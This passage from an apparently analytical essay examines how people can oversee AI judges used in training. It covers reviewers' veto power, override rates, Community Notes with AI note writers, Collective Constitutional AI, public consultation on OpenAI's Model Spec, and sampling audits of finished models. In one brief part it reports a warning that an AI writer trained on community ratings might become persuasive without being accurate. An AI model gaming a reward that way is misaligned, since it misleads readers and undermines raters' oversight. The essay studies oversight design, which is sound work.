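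A reviewer also needs the power to block a release, which takes more than an override button. If she rejects a model, the developer must not release it, and her manager must not be able to quietly reverse her decision or replace her with someone more agreeable. Without this protection, she could be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where she takes the blame for a system she couldn't stop. For a panel, the developer could publish the rule before the vote and have an outside body enforce it. The power to block doesn't help if a reviewer always defers, but without it no other remedy can make her approval meaningful.

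### Reading an override rate

Outsiders will naturally want to know how often reviewers say no. The number is easy to publish and easy to misread. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 verdicts are faulty, and compare four reviewers:

| Reviewer | Override rate | Faulty verdicts blocked, out of 50 | Sound verdicts blocked, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Reads carefully | 5% | 45 | 5 |
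| Blocks one verdict in 20 at random | 5% | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 25 | 475 |

The careful reviewer and the one who blocks at random have the same override rate, although the careful one catches 90% of the faults and the random one catches 5%. The coin-tosser looks the most independent of the four reviewers but pays no attention. An override rate near zero may mean that nobody is reading, that the judge is very good, or that the developer fixed most problems before review. A high rate may come from a poor judge, a biased reviewer, or a panel that has sincerely decided that the chatbot shouldn't take sides in politics.

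A published override rate is more informative alongside other figures, such as how many planted faults reviewers caught, how many sound verdicts they blocked, and how often their first answers differed from the judge's. People disagree about which verdicts are sound on contested questions, so for a panel with authority, the split-panel result and a record of what the developer did after each refusal would be more useful. A minimum override rate would be a bad idea, because reviewers could meet it by blocking verdicts that nobody cares about.

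## Should people approve single outputs, the judge's principles or the finished model?

An attentive reviewer with real power can still spend her time on the wrong decision. A developer could ask people to approve individual outputs, the principles an AI judge applies to them, or the finished model. These options differ in who decides, whether the decision binds the developer, how much work people must do, and how much is left to the AI judge.

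### People rate every note

In the Community Notes programme on the social network X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Until September 2025, only people could submit notes.

Li, De and colleagues (2025), three of whom worked on Community Notes, proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that AI systems should write notes alongside people, but that only people should rate them. They argued that people trust the system because of who rates the notes, regardless of who writes them. In their view, if a diverse community kept the final say, AI could make the programme faster and larger without turning it into another kind of top-down fact-checking, which much of the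 public distrusts. The argument is partly about perceived legitimacy, but the rule also gives raters real power, because no note reaches the wider public without their approval.

The scoring method makes it hard for one political side to outvote the other. It treats each rating as the sum of a general baseline, the rater's usual generosity, the note's helpfulness score, and the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's slant. To see the effect, leave out the first two terms and place the raters' viewpoints at −1 and +1. Suppose 90 raters on one side give a note 1 and 10 on the other side give it 0. Its average is 0.9, but its helpfulness score is only 0.5, because slant accounts for the rest (0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0). A note that averages 0.7 on both sides scores 0.7 and beats it. (The real method also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.)

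Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested an AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same set of posts. Of the AI notes, 13.1% reached helpful status, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. But the AI could not start until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes came later and collected a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. When Li and Bakker compared individual ratings, moderate raters scored the AI notes about ten points higher on a 100-point scale, and the advantage shrank towards both political extremes. When the same rater judged an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of comparisons were ties.

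The AI writer was weakest at judging when a note was needed. Critical raters marked its notes "not needed" 36.6% of the time, compared with 25.7% for human notes, often because it had corrected a joke or an opinion. People can't settle whether a joke needs correcting by checking sources, so this is a good decision to leave to human judgment.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports the operator's own results for June 2026. The company's AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using 22% of the ratings. Although people approve every published note, the daily number of helpful notes, human and AI combined, grew by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived.

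### What people never get to rate

The AI keeps a great deal of discretion even here, because it decides what to put in front of people. In June 2026 the largest feed contained 682,889 posts that users had questioned in some way. One model discarded 83% of them as unlikely to earn a helpful note. The AI writer drafted notes on 76,787 of the rest, and other models rejected most of the drafts, so that people could rate its notes on only 8,981 posts. They approved notes on 946. (The writer could return to some of the other posts later, when more users had asked for a note.)

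The feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which people had written a helpful note themselves, and the first filter reduced that to 55.8%, dropping nearly a quarter of those it received. People can correct such omissions because they may write a note on any post, and 30% of the posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal. A panel that could only approve or reject what an AI judge sent it could not correct such omissions.

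Another model uses incoming ratings to predict which notes will fail and withdraws them, sometimes after only three ratings. X lets AI withdraw a note based on a prediction, but publishes one only after real people's ratings support it. This is a sensible way to save raters' time, because a wrongly withdrawn note just leaves the post uncorrected, as it was before. If X published notes based on predictions, it could present a note as approved by people when they hadn't approved it.

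Some critics think it matters who writes the notes, as well as who rates them. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and complains that power is passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. By Li and colleagues' argument, this hardly matters as long as people do the rating. But raters can approve only the notes that are proposed, and a few operators now influence which posts get corrected and in which languages.

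In February 2026 X also began letting people suggest changes to notes that an AI drafts and revises. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. According to an AI model that compared successive versions, the system adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgement. Rejecting most value judgements may be right for notes about facts. But if a developer used the same method for replies to bereaved people, it would be asking people about their values and then letting the AI discard nearly all of their answers.

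Only 1.8% of these collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The median note had five raters, and about 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. De and colleagues found that revision improved the notes, but each new version needs new approval from people who may have lost interest.

Li and colleagues also wanted to train AI writers on the community's verdicts, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would respond to a note, then use the resulting helpfulness score as the reward. They warned that an AI writer trained this way might become persuasive without being accurate, or settle into a bland, inoffensive style. Miller and colleagues report that one of their writing models learned from what people had previously found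 helpful. Their results count helpful ratings, so they cannot show whether the notes stayed accurate.

Community Notes suits outputs that many people read and that can wait for enough ratings. A reply to the grieving user has one reader, and ten strangers would have to read about her father before she got an answer. Only the user can reasonably approve each private reply. The volunteers on X are also self-selected, so their legitimacy depends on open participation and agreement between opposing sides, not on the fair selection that Coyne requires of a panel.

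### A thousand Americans write a constitution

People who approve principles no longer make the individual decisions. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to write the principles an AI would apply in training.

They recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company and matched them to the population by age, gender, income and region. The company's tools did not allow matching by race. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. The screening improved the answers but made the sample less representative, since the resulting model would affect the excluded people too.

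Participants voted on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own after at least 30 votes. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven drawn from Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful or beyond what training on principles could achieve, which left 275.

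To choose among these statements, the researchers used software that sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other group that did. A statement with 90% support in one group and 50% in the other scores 0.45, while one with 86% in both scores 0.74. The researchers set the cut-off at about 0.72 so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They merged similar statements by hand.

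A majority was not enough to get a statement into the constitution, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Even if everyone in one group agreed with a statement, it needed about 72% of the other group as well. This protects the smaller group from the larger one, but not a minority too small to form its own group. It also means that the constitution gives the least guidance on the questions that divide people most. If the two groups split over whether a chatbot may argue for legalising assisted dying, neither side's principle would be included, and the AI judge would have to choose between replies C and D without a principle on that question.

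Huang and colleagues used Constitutional AI to train one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, without changing the training algorithms. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social dimensions, and the two did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, the public's model tended to reframe the matter positively where the other refused to answer.

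This is good evidence that a developer can let the public write principles without making the model worse. It is weaker evidence that the model does what the public wanted, because the researchers had no direct measure of how closely it followed the principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how well a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution. Until a developer can measure that, members of the public who approve a principle cannot easily tell whether the model follows it.

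### Could the participants bind the company?

OpenAI consulted the public about an existing document, its Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about model behaviour and compared their views with the document. They largely agreed with it, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they did not. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions earlier pilot studies with about 1,000 people.

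The two exercises gave people different kinds of influence. Anthropic's participants proposed rules and voted on them, so they could raise subjects the company had not thought of. OpenAI compared people's opinions with its own text and then decided which disagreements to act on.

Neither group could bind the company. The researchers told participants in the first exercise that it would produce rules for training a chatbot, and they did train one. But nothing in the process required Anthropic to release that model or to use the public's principles in Claude. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI fairly describes its exercise as a mechanism for public feedback. The company also says that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, yet under this process it alone decides which of the public's views to adopt.

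Both groups therefore provided evidence but had no authority. To give them authority, the company would have had to make a promise beforehand, for example to adopt every principle that passed a published threshold, or to return any principle it wished to drop to the same people, with its reasons. Such a promise would require almost no extra labour, but the company would give up control, which is presumably why companies prefer to ask for feedback.

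### How many replies must a panel read?

A representative panel could instead judge the finished model. It could read a random sample of replies and refuse to ratify the model if it found too many of them unacceptable. Suppose 1% of all replies are unacceptable. The chance that n random replies include none of these is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 299, so a panel that reads 299 replies has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the panel recognises only half of the unacceptable replies it reads, the chance that it finds none is 0.995ⁿ, and it must read 598 replies to have a 95% chance of finding one.

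Auditing a sample of replies takes far less work than rating every pair. At 25 verdicts an hour, reading 299 replies once takes about 12 hours and reading 598 takes about 24, compared with 400 hours for rating 10,000 pairs. The sample does not grow with the training data. Rating 100,000 pairs once would take 4,000 hours, but auditing 299 replies would still take about 12.

The audit saves less time if the panel works carefully. If seven members each spend ten minutes on every one of 299 replies, the audit takes about 350 hours, nearly as long as one quick rating of all 10,000 pairs. The panel could audit the judge's verdicts in the same way. Buyl and colleagues found that a model can lose its raters' priorities in training, so the panel should still read the finished model's replies.

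Finding one bad reply does not settle whether the panel should reject the model. A model with only 0.1% of its replies unacceptable would still show at least one in a sample of 299 about 26% of the time. If the panel rejected a model only after finding two or more, it would reject the 0.1% model about 4% of the time, but would approve a model with 1% unacceptable replies about 20% of the time. The panel should choose the rule before it starts reading, because afterwards the developer will have an interest in a lenient one.

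A random sample also provides little information about rare subjects. If one conversation in 1,000 concerns assisted dying, there is a 74% chance that 299 random replies will include none about it, and the panel could unknowingly ratify a model that always chose reply D on that subject. The developer should draw a separate sample for each contested subject. Reading 299 replies on each of ten subjects once would take about 120 hours.

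Even a well-designed audit ends with the panel approving or rejecting the whole model. A panel might admire the way the model comforts the bereaved and object strongly to reply D, but it would have to accept or reject both. It would also decide after the developer had spent the money, when refusal is most expensive and the pressure to approve is greatest. The developer could reduce that pressure by letting the panel ratify subject by subject and releasing the model with a restriction, such as drawing no conclusions about assisted dying. As with any ratification, none of this helps if members skim or the developer can keep resubmitting until a sample happens to pass.

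The table compares the three stages. Its hours assume 25 verdicts an hour, or 15 seconds for a vote on a one-sentence statement.

| What people approve | Who decides | Does the decision bind? | Human labour | What the AI still decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each output, as in Community Notes | Volunteers with opposing viewpoints | Yes, while X keeps its rule | 4,000 hours for 10,000 outputs, at ten ratings each | Which of its drafts people see |
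| Principles, as in Anthropic's exercise | A sample of American adults | No | About 160 hours of voting | How each principle applies and which one wins a conflict |
| The finished model, by audit | A representative panel | Only if the developer commits itself beforehand | 12 hours for one reading of 299 replies, 84 for seven | Every verdict, until the panel refuses the model |

The ten ratings per output are roughly the minimum a note needs to reach helpful status. Rating every output takes by far the most work of the three options, but it is the only one in which people approve exactly what others will read.

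### One decision, many verdicts

Approving principles takes little effort, but it is of little use if it confers no legitimacy. The best argument that it does comes from how governments delegate. Voters' representatives create a food-safety agency, give it a purpose, and can change its powers or abolish it, but voters do not approve each inspector's decision. Coyne compares raters with independent agencies, and the comparison extends to an AI judge because the public could delegate authority to it in much the same way. One decision would then cover 10,000 verdicts or ten million, and people would keep their standing because they could take that authority back.

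Approving the judge's principles may settle very little. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that the principles in Collective Constitutional AI are vague and come with no way to tell which should take priority in a given case. Their examples include "The AI should not give advice", "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". The first seems to favour reply A for the grieving user, although its supporters may have been thinking of medical or financial advice. The second doesn't help choose between the replies, and the third leaves open which reply is right. Buyl and colleagues found that principles from this project conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In those cases, an AI judge chosen by the developer decides which principles take priority.

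Vague principles are a reason to supervise an AI judge more closely, but they do not rule out delegation altogether. Regulators have vague mandates too. One told to act in the public interest has wide discretion, and few people conclude that everything it does is illegitimate. But a regulator usually has to publish its reasons and hear objections, courts can overturn its decisions, and its past rulings limit what it can do next. An AI judge that compares replies in a training run has none of these checks unless somebody adds them.

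It also matters whether people meant to leave the choice to the judge. If a panel votes to let the judge decide how much sympathy a chatbot should express before giving advice, it has knowingly approved the judge's discretion over tone. But someone who voted for "be balanced" because she took it to mean reply C has not authorised a judge that reads it as permitting reply D. The developer could tell these cases apart by showing people sample verdicts before they vote. If many of them change their minds after seeing how the judge applies a principle, they had approved its wording but not how the judge uses it.

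People could go further and decide some of the hard cases themselves. Klingefjord and colleagues mention proposals to supplement a constitution with directions for particular cases, as case law supplements statutes, but they object that someone has to say in advance who the experts are. A representative panel would avoid that problem on questions that don't require expertise. At ten minutes each, it could decide 50 cases in a little over eight hours. The judge would then have to follow those decisions in similar cases, and an auditor could check this by testing it on new pairs. Much would still depend on which cases the judge treats as similar, but the panel's decisions would constrain its choice between C and D.

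The argument from agencies also depends on people being able to withdraw the power, and the rules for withdrawal can make this much harder. If the judge's mandate continues until two-thirds of a panel votes to end it, it can survive with the support of 34%. It needs more than half if it expires after two years unless a majority renews it. An expiry date also gives people an occasion to review the mandate, which they might otherwise never do.

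If the public withdraws its approval and changes the principles, an AI judge can relabel 10,000 pairs without 400 hours of human work. But the developer still has to pay for retraining, and may say that it cannot afford to. It could make the power of withdrawal credible by keeping an earlier approved model ready to replace the new one.

Withdrawing approval cannot undo what the model has already done. If the judge turns out to favour advice too strongly, some mourners will have had brisk replies, but the next version can be gentler. If it favours reply D in the month before a referendum on assisted dying, people will have voted by the time a panel revokes the judge's mandate. The panel should decide the referendum case before the developer releases the model.
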